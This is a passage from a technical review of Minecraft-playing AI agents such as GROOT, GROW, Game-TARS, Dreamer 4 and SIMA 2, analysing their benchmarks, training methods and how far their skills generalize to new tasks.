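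GROOT has two main parts. An encoder watches the reference video and compresses it into a list of numbers, *g*, and a controller chooses actions based on *g* and what is on the screen. The two learn together from contractors' recordings, without any text. The encoder watches a stretch of play, and the controller has to reproduce the player's actions in that same stretch. Written simply, training minimizes

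−Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *π*(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s<sub>t</sub>*, *g*) + 0.01 × Σ<sub>*τ*</sub> KL(*q* ‖ *p<sub>τ</sub>*)

The first term is VPT's formula with a goal added, and *s* stands for the frames. The second term discourages the encoder from packing *g* with irrelevant details of the scene. It uses KL to measure how far *q*, the distribution of goals inferred from the entire stretch, is from *p<sub>τ</sub>*, the distribution inferred from only the frames up to time *τ*. This penalizes the encoder for information that the earlier frames did not suggest. With this term, GROOT collected twice as much seagrass and 1.5 times as much wood, but it was hardly better at using a bow.

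Cai and colleagues compared agents on 30 tasks by asking players to judge pairs of recordings. GROOT was rated 150 points above the best version of STEVE-1, which corresponds to winning about 70% of comparisons. Its advantage was greatest in building and tool use, while STEVE-1 was better at crafting. GROOT built a snow golem, two snow blocks topped with a carved pumpkin, in 60% of attempts. It often failed because it could not tell apart the items in the row of slots at the bottom of the screen.

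In a longer test, the agents started with a diamond pickaxe and had ten minutes to find diamonds. GROOT followed a video of digging down and then, once it was deep enough, a video of mining horizontally. It found diamonds in 4 of 25 attempts (16%), while STEVE-1 found none because it could not stay at the right depth. People had chosen the steps and their order, as they had for STEVE-1's towers.

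Cai and colleagues also spliced a video of chopping trees together with one of hunting animals. With the spliced video as its instruction, GROOT collected wood in a forest and killed animals on a plain, at about 60% of the rate it reached with a video of one activity. This is modest evidence for skill recombination, because one instruction drew on two skills and the surroundings affected which one the agent used.

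A reference video shows GROOT much of what it would have to work out for itself in a test of means-end reasoning. Cai and colleagues recorded the videos in different landscapes from the test, so GROOT could not succeed by repeating the same movements, but it did not have to discover that a snow golem requires a pumpkin. Some of the building tasks were rare in its training recordings or possibly missing from them, so its success with the golem suggests that it could apply practiced actions to an unfamiliar target when shown how.

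### How Minecraft Universe sets and scores tasks

MCU's 3,452 atomic tasks fall into 11 categories, including crafting, mining, building and combat. Zheng and colleagues generated many of them from the game's data by adding a crafting task for each item the game lists as craftable. They took others from the Minecraft wiki, earlier benchmarks, and suggestions from language models and expert players.

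OpenAI's GPT-4o writes MCU's starting setups as commands that fill the inventory, set the weather and place animals or ore nearby. Zheng and colleagues told it to provide more than enough of every ingredient and any tool the task needs, but never the finished item. In their example for making a crafting table, the player receives 64 planks, though the recipe needs only four. An atomic crafting task therefore tests only whether the agent can open the right menu, find the recipe and move the items.

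GPT-4o also judges the recordings. It first writes criteria for the task under six headings, including task progress, material usage and creative attempts. It then looks at one frame in every 30 (one every 1.5 seconds) and rates the recording from 0 to 1 under each heading. These scores are not success rates, because a progress score of 0.5 could mean that the agent finished the task in half its attempts or that it got about halfway in every attempt.

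To check the judge, Zheng and colleagues collected 500 recordings of 60 tasks and had 20 experienced players rate samples of them. The table shows each automatic judge's F1 score, out of 100, for identifying the recording that players preferred. MiniCPM and JARVIS-VLA are open models that process images and text.

| Type of task | MineCLIP | MiniCPM | JARVIS-VLA | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 11.0 | 65.0 | 73.0 | 100.0 |
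| Building | 45.0 | 43.0 | 62.0 | 85.0 |
| Crafting | 44.0 | 80.0 | 73.0 | 62.0 |
| Mining | 73.0 | 59.0 | 84.0 | 73.0 |
| Exploring | 0.0 | 53.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 |
| Average | 34.6 | 60.0 | 71.4 | 84.0 |

MineCLIP had recognized success well on four of MineDojo's simplest creative tasks, but it judged this wider range of tasks poorly. GPT-4o was far better on average, though crafting was its weakest category and both open models beat it there. Items in a crafting menu are small and a player can move them quickly, so a model given one frame every 1.5 seconds could easily miss what happened.

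The comparison covered 236 pairs in which players picked a clear winner. Zheng and colleagues left out ties and pairs where both attempts were bad, although weak agents probably produce many of those. The 91.5% agreement they report is the average F1 score across the six headings, with 84 for task progress and 100 for creativity.

The perfect score for creativity is misleading. When players and GPT-4o rated single recordings, their scores had a correlation of 0.78 for task progress but only 0.63 for creativity, the lowest of the six criteria. Correlations between players were only slightly higher, at 0.83 for task progress and 0.69 for creativity. GPT-4o is therefore almost as good a substitute for a player as another player, but small differences in creativity scores mean little with either kind of rater.

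### Crafting, mining and building

Zheng and colleagues tested the four agents on 30 atomic tasks and five composed tasks, which combine several skills or start from an empty inventory. They ran each task with 30 random seeds. STEVE-1 received text, and GROOT received a video of a person doing the same task. Several of the published averages do not match the individual scores, so those below are recalculated from the scores.

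| Average task progress | GROOT | STEVE-1 | VPT (BC) | VPT (RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Mining | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Building | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Composed | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

The correction matters most for the composed tasks. VPT (RL) has a much higher printed average than GROOT, 0.34 to 0.23, but averaging the individual scores puts GROOT slightly ahead.

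In crafting, STEVE-1 was barely better than VPT (RL), which was given no information about what to make. VPT (RL) scored 0.70 for a cake, an item unrelated to the steps it follows to get diamonds, while GROOT scored 0.35 when given a video. The scoring may explain some of this, because Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to pay attention to whether the agent opened the recipe book. An agent that opens it regardless of the task could therefore earn partial credit. The supplied ingredients also limit what an agent is likely to make. For these reasons, and because GPT-4o is a weak judge of crafting, the crafting scores are poor evidence that an agent interpreted its target correctly.

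Instructions made a clearer difference in mining. GROOT scored 0.81 on diamond ore and STEVE-1 scored 0.35, compared with 0.30 for VPT (BC) and 0.15 for VPT (RL). STEVE-1 did best on the quickest tasks, scoring 0.95 on grass and 0.85 on dirt.

Among the building tasks, the agents' scores differed most when the task had a definite procedure. GROOT scored 0.65 on building a snow golem, compared with 0.05 for STEVE-1 and no more than 0.13 for either version of VPT. GROOT was given a video that showed which blocks to stack, while STEVE-1 would have had to know this from the text instruction alone. STEVE-1 did better on building a simple pillar, which repeats a single action, scoring 0.60 to GROOT's 0.40.

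Results on MCU-Turbo, a larger set of 100 tasks, suggest that the ability to take instructions helped surprisingly little overall. STEVE-1 averaged 31.4% progress on the simple versions, compared with 29.1% for VPT (BC). On the hard versions they were nearly tied, at 23.1% and 23.0%. Much of STEVE-1's score may therefore come from ordinary play. Creativity was low throughout. STEVE-1 scored 6.4% for creative attempts on the simple versions, with a lower score on tasks that Zheng and colleagues class as creative (4.7%) than on programmatic ones (7.7%).

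### The agent tuned for diamonds

The individual scores on composed tasks show how much VPT (RL) depended on the target.

| Composed task | GROOT | STEVE-1 | VPT (BC) | VPT (RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a crafting table from scratch | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Mine a diamond from scratch | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Dye and shear a sheep | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Till soil and plant seeds | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
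| Prepare a gift | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

VPT (RL) made 0.90 progress on crafting a table from scratch, twice as much as any other agent, but none on tilling and planting. The crafting table was not a new target, since it was one of the 15 items that had earned the agent reward, while farming was off-path. The agent receives no instruction, so it behaves the same way whatever the task, and that behavior includes making a crafting table but not farming. Cai and colleagues also found that this model began by looking for trees wherever they placed it.

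VPT (RL)'s scores on atomic tasks also fit a memorized routine, and the lack of instructions explains them less easily. An agent that reasoned back from a goal should do better when most of the steps are already done. But VPT (RL) scored 0.50 on making a crafting table with planks already in its inventory, compared with 0.90 from scratch, while the other three agents scored the same on both versions. With diamond ore and a suitable pickaxe provided, VPT (RL) scored 0.15, compared with 0.50 when it started from nothing.

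Part of this gap could come from the criteria, since a task that starts from scratch can give credit for early steps such as chopping wood, at which VPT (RL) excels. In the earlier experiments, Jucys and colleagues also found that VPT usually used logs they had placed in its inventory, so it can skip a step in its routine, at least in a situation close to those it had practiced.

VPT (RL)'s zero on planting is weaker evidence that training for diamonds destroyed a skill, because VPT (BC) also scored zero. On the three composed tasks outside the diamond path, the two versions averaged about the same, 0.12 for VPT (BC) and 0.10 for VPT (RL). The loss is clearer on atomic tasks, where progress after the diamond training fell from 0.55 to 0.35 on fighting sheep, from 0.45 to 0.25 on sleeping in a bed, and from 0.75 to 0.50 on finding a village. Cai and colleagues concluded that the model had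 lost most of its abilities outside the diamond path.

### Combining skills

GROOT's score of 0.50 on tilling and planting is the best sign of recombination in the table, because preparing soil and placing seeds are separate actions that must happen in order. However, the video supplied that order, so the result shows that GROOT could follow a multi-step sequence but not whether it could have planned one itself.

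This ability was fragile. GROOT scored 0.05 on MCU's task of dyeing and shearing a sheep, yet Cai and colleagues had found that it did about as well as human players on a task with the same two steps. In their version, five sheep were nearby and the player started with the shears and dye in hand. They also warned that GROOT was very sensitive to the choice of reference video. A small change in either the starting situation or the video may have been enough to make it fail.

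STEVE-1 had more trouble with composed tasks in a larger experiment, which included 60 tasks such as "find melon and mine lodestone". Zheng and colleagues suspect that the instructions were too long, since STEVE-1 works best with short prompts. If so, its low scores partly reflect difficulty with long instructions and do not show that it cannot combine skills. Lifshitz and colleagues avoided this difficulty by chaining prompts so that the agent had one goal at a time, and their results are the strongest evidence that STEVE-1 can recombine skills.

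### The same task in a harder setting

Zheng and colleagues also tested GROOT on simple and hard versions of six atomic tasks, with ten seeds for each version. Both versions of a task had the same goal, but the hard version added distractions or made the surroundings more complicated.

| Task progress | Simple | Hard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a Nether portal | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Mine iron ore | 0.56 | 0.60 | +0.04 |
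| Craft a cake | 0.35 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Fight skeletons | 0.56 | 0.30 | −0.26 |
| Carve a pumpkin | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Sleep in a bed | 0.85 | 0.50 | −0.35 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.14 |

Zheng and colleagues describe mining iron, crafting a cake and fighting skeletons as relatively stable, but fighting skeletons had the second-largest drop of the six tasks. With ten seeds per version, the smaller changes could easily be due to chance.

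Sleeping in a bed requires the agent only to find the bed and right-click on it. In the simple version, the bed stood directly in front of the agent on an empty plain. In the hard version, both were inside a house, and GROOT sometimes clicked on a chest or left the house. The task needs no tools or intermediate steps, so planning was not the difficulty. GROOT seems to have learned to perform an action when the view is familiar, without reliably learning which object the action is for. This fits a memorized routine better than a reusable skill. It also limits recombination, because a chain of skills fails if any of them depends on an uncluttered starting scene.

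More varied training can reduce this problem. In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents to hunt sheep, with between 100 and 10 million starting situations that varied in equipment, landscape, nearby creatures and distance to the sheep. Agents trained on few situations did well on those but much worse on the full range. The gap narrowed as the number of situations grew, and it took as many as 10 million to close it. Even so, the agents did not learn to look around first when the sheep started behind them, and they often wandered off toward something else.

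## GROW: training on eight tasks and testing on 800

Wu and colleagues released GROW, a method for training Minecraft agents by reinforcement learning, in May 2026. Their agent first imitated human play and then practiced only eight tasks for reward. Its success rate rose on those eight and on hundreds of others. This is good evidence that the benefits of reinforcement learning spread beyond the practiced tasks, but much weaker evidence that the agent could do something new. It already had some success on the other tasks, and the human play it imitated probably included many of them.

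### How the agent learns

The agent is a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together. It started as Qwen2-VL, an open model with seven billion parameters. Its only view of the game is the screen, and at each decision it outputs four consecutive keyboard and mouse actions, which together last a fifth of a second.

The model first trained on about 259,000 examples of game knowledge, mostly exercises in locating objects in images. It then imitated recordings from VPT's contractors. Wu and colleagues cut these into samples, each pairing one screen image with the player's next four actions. They give the total as 3 million samples in one place and about 4 million in another, or roughly 170 to 220 hours of play.

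Reinforcement learning came last and covered eight tasks:

- mining diorite (a type of stone) and birch logs
- crafting a furnace and an iron pickaxe, cooking a pork chop and smelting a gold ingot
- killing a skeleton and a blaze (a monster that shoots fire)

For each task, the agent makes eight attempts in parallel. A program reads the game state and gives an attempt a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. GROW adapts an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely. GRPO normally treats a whole attempt as one training example, but a Minecraft attempt can contain more images than the model can take in at once. GROW therefore splits each attempt into single steps and gives each step its own reward:

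*r<sub>i,t</sub>* = *γ*<sup>*H<sub>i</sub>* − *t*</sup> × *R<sub>i</sub>*

Here *R<sub>i</sub>* is the final reward for attempt *i*, *H<sub>i</sub>* is the number of steps in it, and *t* is the position of the step. The discount factor *γ* is 0.995, so steps further from the end receive less credit. GROW then compares each step with all the others from the same eight attempts:

*A<sub>i,t</sub>* = (*r<sub>i,t</sub>* − *μ*) / *σ*

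where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for those steps. Training makes an action more likely if this number, called the advantage, is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose each attempt lasts 200 steps and four of the eight succeed. In a successful attempt, the last step gets a reward of 1 and the first gets 0.995<sup>199</sup>, or about 0.37. Every step in a failed attempt gets 0. The mean reward is about 0.32 and the standard deviation 0.34, so the advantages are about +2.0 for the last successful step, +0.15 for the first, and −0.93 for every failed step. If all eight attempts succeed, the mean rises to 0.63 and the early steps get negative advantages even though they led to success. This probably encourages the agent to finish quickly. It averaged 128 steps on mining tasks, compared with 263 for the fastest earlier agent in Wu and colleagues'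 comparison.

The comparison is crude because it mixes steps from very different situations. A step can score well just because it came near the end. Wu and colleagues show that if all attempts are about equally long, the training objective splits into two parts. One favors every step of a successful attempt over every step of a failed one, as ordinary GRPO would, and the other favors later steps within successful attempts. The discount must be mild for this to work. With *γ* at 0.9, a step 50 steps before the end gets only 0.5% of the credit. The success rate for crafting and smelting was 34.9% at that setting, compared with 68.4% at 0.995.

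### How much of the gain carried over

The table shows success rates in percent before and after reinforcement learning. The last column is the gain on the left-out tasks divided by the gain on the trained ones. For mining, this is 17.3 points divided by 55.0.

| Task group | Number of trained tasks | Trained tasks | Left-out tasks | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 2 | 35.0 → 90.0 | 41.9 → 59.2 | 0.31 |
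| Crafting and smelting | 4 | 10.0 → 92.5 | 21.3 → 68.2 | 0.57 |
| Combat | 2 | 45.0 → 85.0 | 19.8 → 47.5 | 0.69 |

These shares are rough because each is based on so few trained tasks. If the published standard deviations measure the spread between tasks, the two combat tasks had success rates of 30% and 60% before reinforcement learning and 70% and 100% after it. Depending on how these scores pair up, one task may have gained only 10 points and the other 70. Dividing by a single task's gain could therefore give a share anywhere from 0.40 to 2.8.

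The ranking also depends on how one adjusts for different starting success rates. The left-out combat tasks started at less than half the success rate of the trained ones, so they had more room to improve. If the gain is instead measured as the proportion of failures that reinforcement learning eliminated, the shares become 0.35 for mining, 0.65 for crafting and smelting, and 0.47 for combat. Mining gains still carry over least, but crafting and smelting now rank above combat.

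*Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar, earlier experiment with more trained tasks, ten in each group. Its agent, CrossHA, can switch between raw keyboard and mouse actions and higher-level commands. After reinforcement learning, it scored 83.7% on trained crafting tasks and 78.8% on new ones. CrossHA's score dropped much more for mining, from 70.7% to 40.0%, and for combat, from 52.1% to 28.4%. A version limited to raw actions fell from 96.2% to 69.8% on crafting, close to GROW's 92.5% and 68.2%.

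He and colleagues do not give scores from before reinforcement learning for the same split, so some of these gaps may have come from the choice of tasks. In GROW's combat results, the trained tasks were already 25.2 points ahead before reinforcement learning, compared with 37.5 points after it.

Most of the transfer in mining and combat does not depend on GROW's way of assigning credit. Wu and colleagues also trained the same starting model with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Across all the test tasks, the PPO-trained model reached 58.2% on mining and 45.4% on combat, compared with 59.6% and 49.0% for GROW. GROW did much better only in crafting and smelting, where it reached 68.4% compared with 43.9% for PPO.

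### What the agent had already imitated

Wu and colleagues call the gains on left-out tasks direct evidence that GROW strengthens reusable skills and does not just memorize training trajectories. The gains do rule out one kind of memorization, since an agent that had only learned eight fixed routines would not have improved on hundreds of other tasks. But they don't show whether reinforcement learning made the agent better at routines it had already learned from people.

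"Left out" refers only to the reinforcement learning stage. The imitation data was labeled with whatever players had just obtained or killed, and Wu and colleagues don't describe removing the test tasks from it. If a contractor crafted a stone shovel, the agent could have trained on that recording with an instruction to craft one.

The appendix does not list the resulting tasks or the number of examples for each, so the overlap cannot be counted. Mining stone made up 39.45% of the data before Wu and colleagues reduced the share of the most common tasks, so the data followed what players happened to do. It almost certainly includes everyday targets such as logs and stone tools, but items that players rarely make may be missing. Before reinforcement learning, the agent already succeeded on 41.9% of attempts at left-out mining tasks and about 20% in the other two groups, which also suggests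 that many of the tasks were familiar.

The published averages combine tasks that have human examples with tasks that have none. A more informative test would sort the left-out tasks by their number of human examples. If tasks with no examples improved as much as the rest, this would be strong evidence that the skills transfer to new targets.

Other results suggest that examples of the exact task make a large difference. In *JARVIS-VLA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model by imitation, with more than 100 recorded attempts at each task they tested. It succeeded 88% of the time at mining, 95% at killing creatures, 77% at crafting and 70% at smelting. On the set of more than 800 tasks, its published scores are 30.0% for mining, 18.5% for combat, and 25.1% for crafting and smelting combined. The larger set may be harder, but Li and colleagues also found that success on a task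 stayed at zero until the model had trained on enough examples of it, and then rose as they added more.

Wu and colleagues also ran three tests of particular skills, and these give better evidence of flexible behavior than the averages do:

- To break obsidian with an iron pickaxe, the agent has to keep its aim on one block for a long time. GROW succeeded 63.3% of the time, while the agent before reinforcement learning and JARVIS-VLA never did.
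- When a witch started out of sight, GROW found and killed her 50.0% of the time, while the other two agents always failed.
- When the agent had to craft a cake from a recipe book and inventory full of irrelevant items, success rose from 2.0% to 50.0% with reinforcement learning. JARVIS-VLA scored 40.0%.

The witch test is the most interesting because a fixed sequence of actions would rarely find a moving target. Zheng and colleagues' sheep-hunting agents failed to look around when the sheep started behind them. GROW's agent may have learned to search while fighting skeletons and blazes, which can also move out of view, and applying that habit to a witch would be skill recombination.

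### Why the crafting tests need little planning

As in MCU's atomic tasks, the agent starts GROW's crafting tests with the materials it needs. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the agent makes a stone shovel, a target left out of reinforcement learning. It walks to a crafting table and opens it, then pages through the recipe book until it finds the shovel and clicks on it. The recipe book arranges the ingredients, so the agent does not need to remember the recipe. Crafting a furnace takes the same steps, except that the agent clicks on a different picture. This probably explains why crafting generalized so well to new targets, while each new mining target may require the agent to recognize a different block in a landscape.

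The tasks are also short. The set appears to come from *OpenHA* (2025), which designed and checked nearly 1,000 tasks by hand in the same three groups. For its own tests, *Game-TARS* set the starting conditions so that an agent could finish every task within 600 steps, a small fraction of the steps needed to make a diamond pickaxe starting with nothing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their agent mainly performs atomic tasks and has no memory module for longer ones.

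*Game-TARS* tested how much written reasoning helps an agent in Minecraft. The agent succeeded 55% of the time without written reasoning, 63% when it reasoned only at important moments, and 45% when it had to reason at every step. Reasoning at important moments helped, but the agent kept most of its ability without it. The experiment does not show whether the network planned internally.

### Game-TARS and the value of other games

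ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, trained Game-TARS on recordings from about 500 games, along with images, text and examples of other computer work. Wu and colleagues report that GROW set a new record in all three groups of the 800-task set, but their comparison leaves out CrossHA and the stronger of the two Game-TARS models with published scores on that set.

| Average success rate (%) | Tasks practiced for reward | Mining | Crafting and smelting | Combat |
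|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROW | 8 | 59.6 | 68.4 | 49.0 |
| CrossHA | 30 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 45.1 |
| Game-TARS, dense model | None | 50.4 | 39.1 | 38.1 |
| Game-TARS, MoE-mini model | None | 72.0 | 55.4 | 66.1 |
| JARVIS-VLA | None | 30.0 | 25.1 | 18.5 |

GROW does not lead in any group among the five agents in the table. The comparison is approximate, because the researchers may have used different starting conditions and CrossHA can choose from more actions. Still, the MoE-mini model beat GROW at mining and combat without reinforcement learning on any of the tasks.

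The MoE-mini model's advantage came partly from outside Minecraft. In one experiment, adding 200 billion tokens (small units of text or image data) from other games to the training data raised Minecraft success from 42% to 65%. Adding general images, text and other computer tasks raised it to 72%. The model could not have learned Minecraft's recipes from other games, so the first increase is good evidence that some skills, perhaps aiming, navigating or using menus, carry over between games. But the model had also trained on a large amount of Minecraft play, so the result does not show that it could succeed without examples of the test tasks. ByteDance also tested it on games left out of training entirely. It beat novice players in two of four browser games, but these games tested movement and reactions.

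*Game-TARS* also shows how easily a model trained by imitation can score well by repeating itself, without learning when to change actions. More than 90% of the actions in long recordings repeat the action before, so a model can predict most of them by copying the last one. To discourage this, ByteDance halved the weight of each further repeat in training. Without this weighting, the model predicted 59% of all actions correctly but only 12% of those where the player switched to a different action. With it, overall accuracy fell to 47%, but accuracy on switches rose to 39%. In actual play, the success rate in combat also rose, from 14.5% to 22.2%.

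### ROCKET-3 in other 3D worlds

GROW also works on a simulated table where a robot arm pushes blocks, but Wu and colleagues trained a separate agent for that. Researchers tried ROCKET-3, a Minecraft agent, in other worlds with no further training. In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) give the agent a goal by marking an object in a picture of the scene taken from another viewpoint and specifying an interaction, such as breaking the object or approaching it. The agent has to locate the object using landmarks that appear both in the picture and on its own screen.

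A program generated about 100,000 training tasks by varying the landscape, target, camera angle and distance. Reinforcement learning on these tasks raised average success from 7% to 28%, and success at archery from under 1% to 28%. The imitation data included archery, but the agent had hardly ever succeeded at it, so reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened a rare skill. When Cai and colleagues skipped imitation, reinforcement learning failed. STEVE-1, which takes text instructions, stayed near zero success after the same training. They attribute this to the difficulty of describing a hidden object's location in words, though STEVE-1 may also have started with too little skill to earn any reward.

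The agent then controlled a small robot car that had to reach a ball hidden behind a box. It succeeded in 8 of 12 trials, compared with 3 of 12 for ROCKET-2, the version before reinforcement learning. It also did better than ROCKET-2 at collecting fruit in a simple 3D maze game and at rescuing injured people in a more realistic simulation. These settings are a bigger change for the agent than a new Minecraft seed. But its skills still depended on what it saw. In a white marble hallway, with a ball more than ten meters straight ahead and nothing in the way, the car kept stopping to spin around.

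The tests required the agent to find and interact with objects it had been shown, so they provide no evidence about crafting or choosing intermediate goals. In Minecraft, ROCKET-3 rarely built a pillar to climb or raised a shield against monsters, even when it needed to. Cai and colleagues suspect that it had learned these skills through imitation but that reinforcement learning never rewarded them. If so, the agent could have a useful skill and still not use it to reach its goal.

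### Dreamer 4 and the route to diamonds

Dreamer 4's training method might seem better suited to planning. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a world model, a network that predicts what a player will see after each keyboard or mouse action. The agent never played the actual game during training. It first imitated the players in the VPT contractor recordings, then practiced inside the world model, which generated the video while another part of the network estimated the rewards.

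The world model can apply what it has learned about actions to places it has seen only on video. In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues gave it video from all of Minecraft's dimensions but recorded actions only from the Overworld, where players normally start. In the Nether and the End, its predictions improved 76% to 80% as much as they would have with all the actions. A model with no video of those places made poor predictions in the Nether. As with GROW, the test left out one kind of training data while another kind still covered the same material.

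The agent itself trained on a much narrower set of goals. Its 20 tasks are all steps toward a diamond or supporting actions, such as mining coal, placing a furnace and using each pickaxe. In the test, Hafner and colleagues gave it a fixed sequence of 25 prompts, beginning with ten logs and 20 planks and ending with diamonds. The agent had to place the furnace and find fuel without being prompted, yet it smelted an iron ingot in 39.5% of episodes. It had seen players do this many times, so imitation is enough to explain the result.

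The agent started each hour-long episode with no items. It made a stone pickaxe in 90.1% of 1,000 episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29.0%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. Practice inside the world model mattered most for the later steps. Without it, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes and never found a diamond. Finding a diamond takes far more steps than any task in GROW's tests, but people had worked out the sequence in advance.

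Hafner and colleagues tested the agent on 12 items, all on the route to diamonds. A human player tried other activities inside the world model, such as building a wall from planks and riding a boat, and completed 14 of 16 tasks. This shows that the model can simulate a wide range of play, but it isn't evidence of what the agent would do. The agent receives its goal as one of 20 fixed codes, none of which stands for a bed.

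## SIMA 2: playing Minecraft without training on it

STEVE-1, GROOT and GROW's agent all imitated recordings of Minecraft. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025 and described in a paper that December, imitated people playing other games. In tests on 50 kinds of Minecraft task, it completed 26 at least some of the time, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed only two. This is good evidence that skills such as chopping and fighting carry over to a game the agent has never practiced. It is much weaker evidence of planning, because the successes named in the paper all involve collecting a basic material or fighting a monster.

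### How SIMA 2 learned to play

SIMA 1, from 2024, learned more than 600 short skills, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2*. It knew only the words in the descriptions that came with its training recordings. The researchers built SIMA 2 from Gemini Flash-Lite, a fast but less capable model in Google's Gemini family that had already learned from large amounts of general material. SIMA 2 sees only the screen. It writes its next few actions as text, which a program turns into key presses and mouse movements, and it can also write out its reasoning or reply to the user.

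The SIMA Team trained the agent in seven commercial games and three research simulators. Some have a lot in common with Minecraft. In Valheim, a survival game, players gather wood, hunt and make tools, and in Space Engineers they mine asteroids and build with blocks.

Most of the training data came from human players. Some played freely and described their actions afterward. Others worked in pairs, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. The paired recordings link words to actions more reliably, because a description written afterward may not match what the player was trying to do. The researchers cut most of the recordings into short clips, each with one instruction.

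These recordings show people's actions but not their reasoning. To teach the agent to reason in words, the researchers had Gemini Pro, a more capable model, add reasoning and dialogue to a relatively small number of successful examples. After this training, when told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", SIMA 2 wrote that this meant the red house down the street and then walked there.

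The last stage of training was reinforcement learning on tasks that each consisted of a saved point in a game, an instruction and a program that checked for success. Contractors proposed many of the tasks by exploring from random points in the games, and the researchers dropped any that a person could not finish in time.

### What the training left out

Minecraft is not among the ten training environments, and *SIMA 2* lists it among the games excluded from reinforcement learning. The paper describes Minecraft as entirely unseen during training, which is accurate for recorded play and for practice. This makes the test stricter than GROW's, where the left-out tasks could still appear in the human recordings.

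Gemini already knew about Minecraft from its earlier training, and the test was meant to draw on that knowledge. The SIMA Team also mixed general Gemini data into the gameplay training to preserve the model's other abilities, and they do not mention removing Minecraft from that data. One caption in the announcement, *SIMA 2*, describes the agent as succeeding "in a game it has never seen before", which is too strong because the model had almost certainly learned from descriptions and pictures of Minecraft.

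The other game with measured results is ASKA, the Viking survival game. The researchers also tried the agent in the adventure game The Gunk and in worlds made by Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates explorable scenes from a prompt, but they did not calculate success rates for these.

### Results on the 50 tasks

The SIMA Team took 50 programmatic tasks from MineDojo's combat, harvest and tech-tree groups and ran each in 15 different worlds, one per seed. The team calls these tasks "task categories", but each has a single goal, such as harvesting dirt.

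SIMA 1 succeeded only at harvesting dirt and fighting spiders. These are among the easiest goals in Minecraft, since dirt is almost everywhere and hostile spiders come to the player. SIMA 1 had seemed to transfer well in earlier tests, where a version trained on all its games but one did nearly as well on the missing game, on average, as an agent trained specifically for it (Google DeepMind, 2024). The SIMA Team suspect that Minecraft was harder because it looks abstract and requires knowledge specific to the game.

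SIMA 2's 26 out of 50 is a count of tasks, not a success rate per attempt. If one success in 15 attempts is enough for a task to count, even an unreliable agent can score well. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts.

SIMA 2's actual success rate was much lower than 52%. The SIMA Team reports that it was "over 10%" higher than SIMA 1's, apparently meaning percentage points. SIMA 1's rate was at most 4%, and that would require success on every attempt at its two tasks. The team also describes SIMA 2 as approaching the level of people new to Minecraft, who succeeded about 19% of the time. SIMA 2's overall rate was therefore probably between 10% and 20%, which would mean it succeeded on roughly 19% to 38% of its attempts at the 26 tasks and on none of its attempts at the rest.

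SIMA 2 did far better in the games it had trained on. SiliconANGLE (2025) gives average success rates of 65% for SIMA 2, 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people in those games. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, credit SIMA 2 with "human-like play", but it trained on all the games they name (No Man's Sky, Valheim and Hydroneer).

### How far up the tech tree it got

*SIMA 2* names six of the 26 successful tasks: harvesting coal, cobblestone and logs, and fighting spiders, zombies and skeletons. The paper does not identify the other 20 or any of the 24 the agent never completed.

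Mining coal or cobblestone requires at least a wooden pickaxe. The paper does not list the starting inventories, and many MineDojo harvest tasks supply the tool. If SIMA 2 started with nothing, it must have made a pickaxe from scratch, which would be impressive in a game it wasn't trained on. If it was given one, it only had to find stone and hold down a button to mine cobblestone. The named successes therefore required crafting a wooden pickaxe at most, and may not have involved any crafting.

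The group names also don't show which tasks involved crafting. MineDojo's harvest tasks include growing food and manufacturing objects, and its tech-tree tasks include using tools as well as crafting them. Some of the 20 unnamed successes could be crafted items, but if SIMA 2 had made an iron pickaxe, the SIMA Team would probably have mentioned it ahead of coal and logs.

The paper also does not explain how the researchers connected SIMA 2, which normally works through menus with a mouse, to MineDojo's single-command crafting. A crafting success could therefore reflect either skill with menus or the correct choice of recipe.

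### The comparison with new players

For a human baseline, the SIMA Team recruited video game players who had never played Minecraft or ASKA. The team gave them written instructions on the basic mechanics and controls. The researchers counted only first attempts, because a player is no longer a real beginner within two or three tasks. The participants succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 MineDojo tasks and 32% on 25 ASKA tasks.

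Both percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks, 3 out of 16 and 8 out of 25, so each task may have had only one scored attempt. If so, the Minecraft figure is very imprecise, because a 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 16 attempts runs from about 7% to 43%.

The SIMA Team caution against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, because people more often failed by running out of time, while the agents failed by exploring poorly. A longer time limit might have helped the people considerably, but it would not help an agent that keeps searching in the wrong place.

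The participants started with a page of instructions and years of practice with similar controls, while SIMA 2 started with extensive practice in similar games and a model that had learned about Minecraft from the web. Counting only first attempts also leaves out how fast the participants improved, which was their main strength. Still, the baseline shows that the tasks are hard for a beginner, so a rate of 10% to 20% is not as bad as it looks.

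### Knowledge and control

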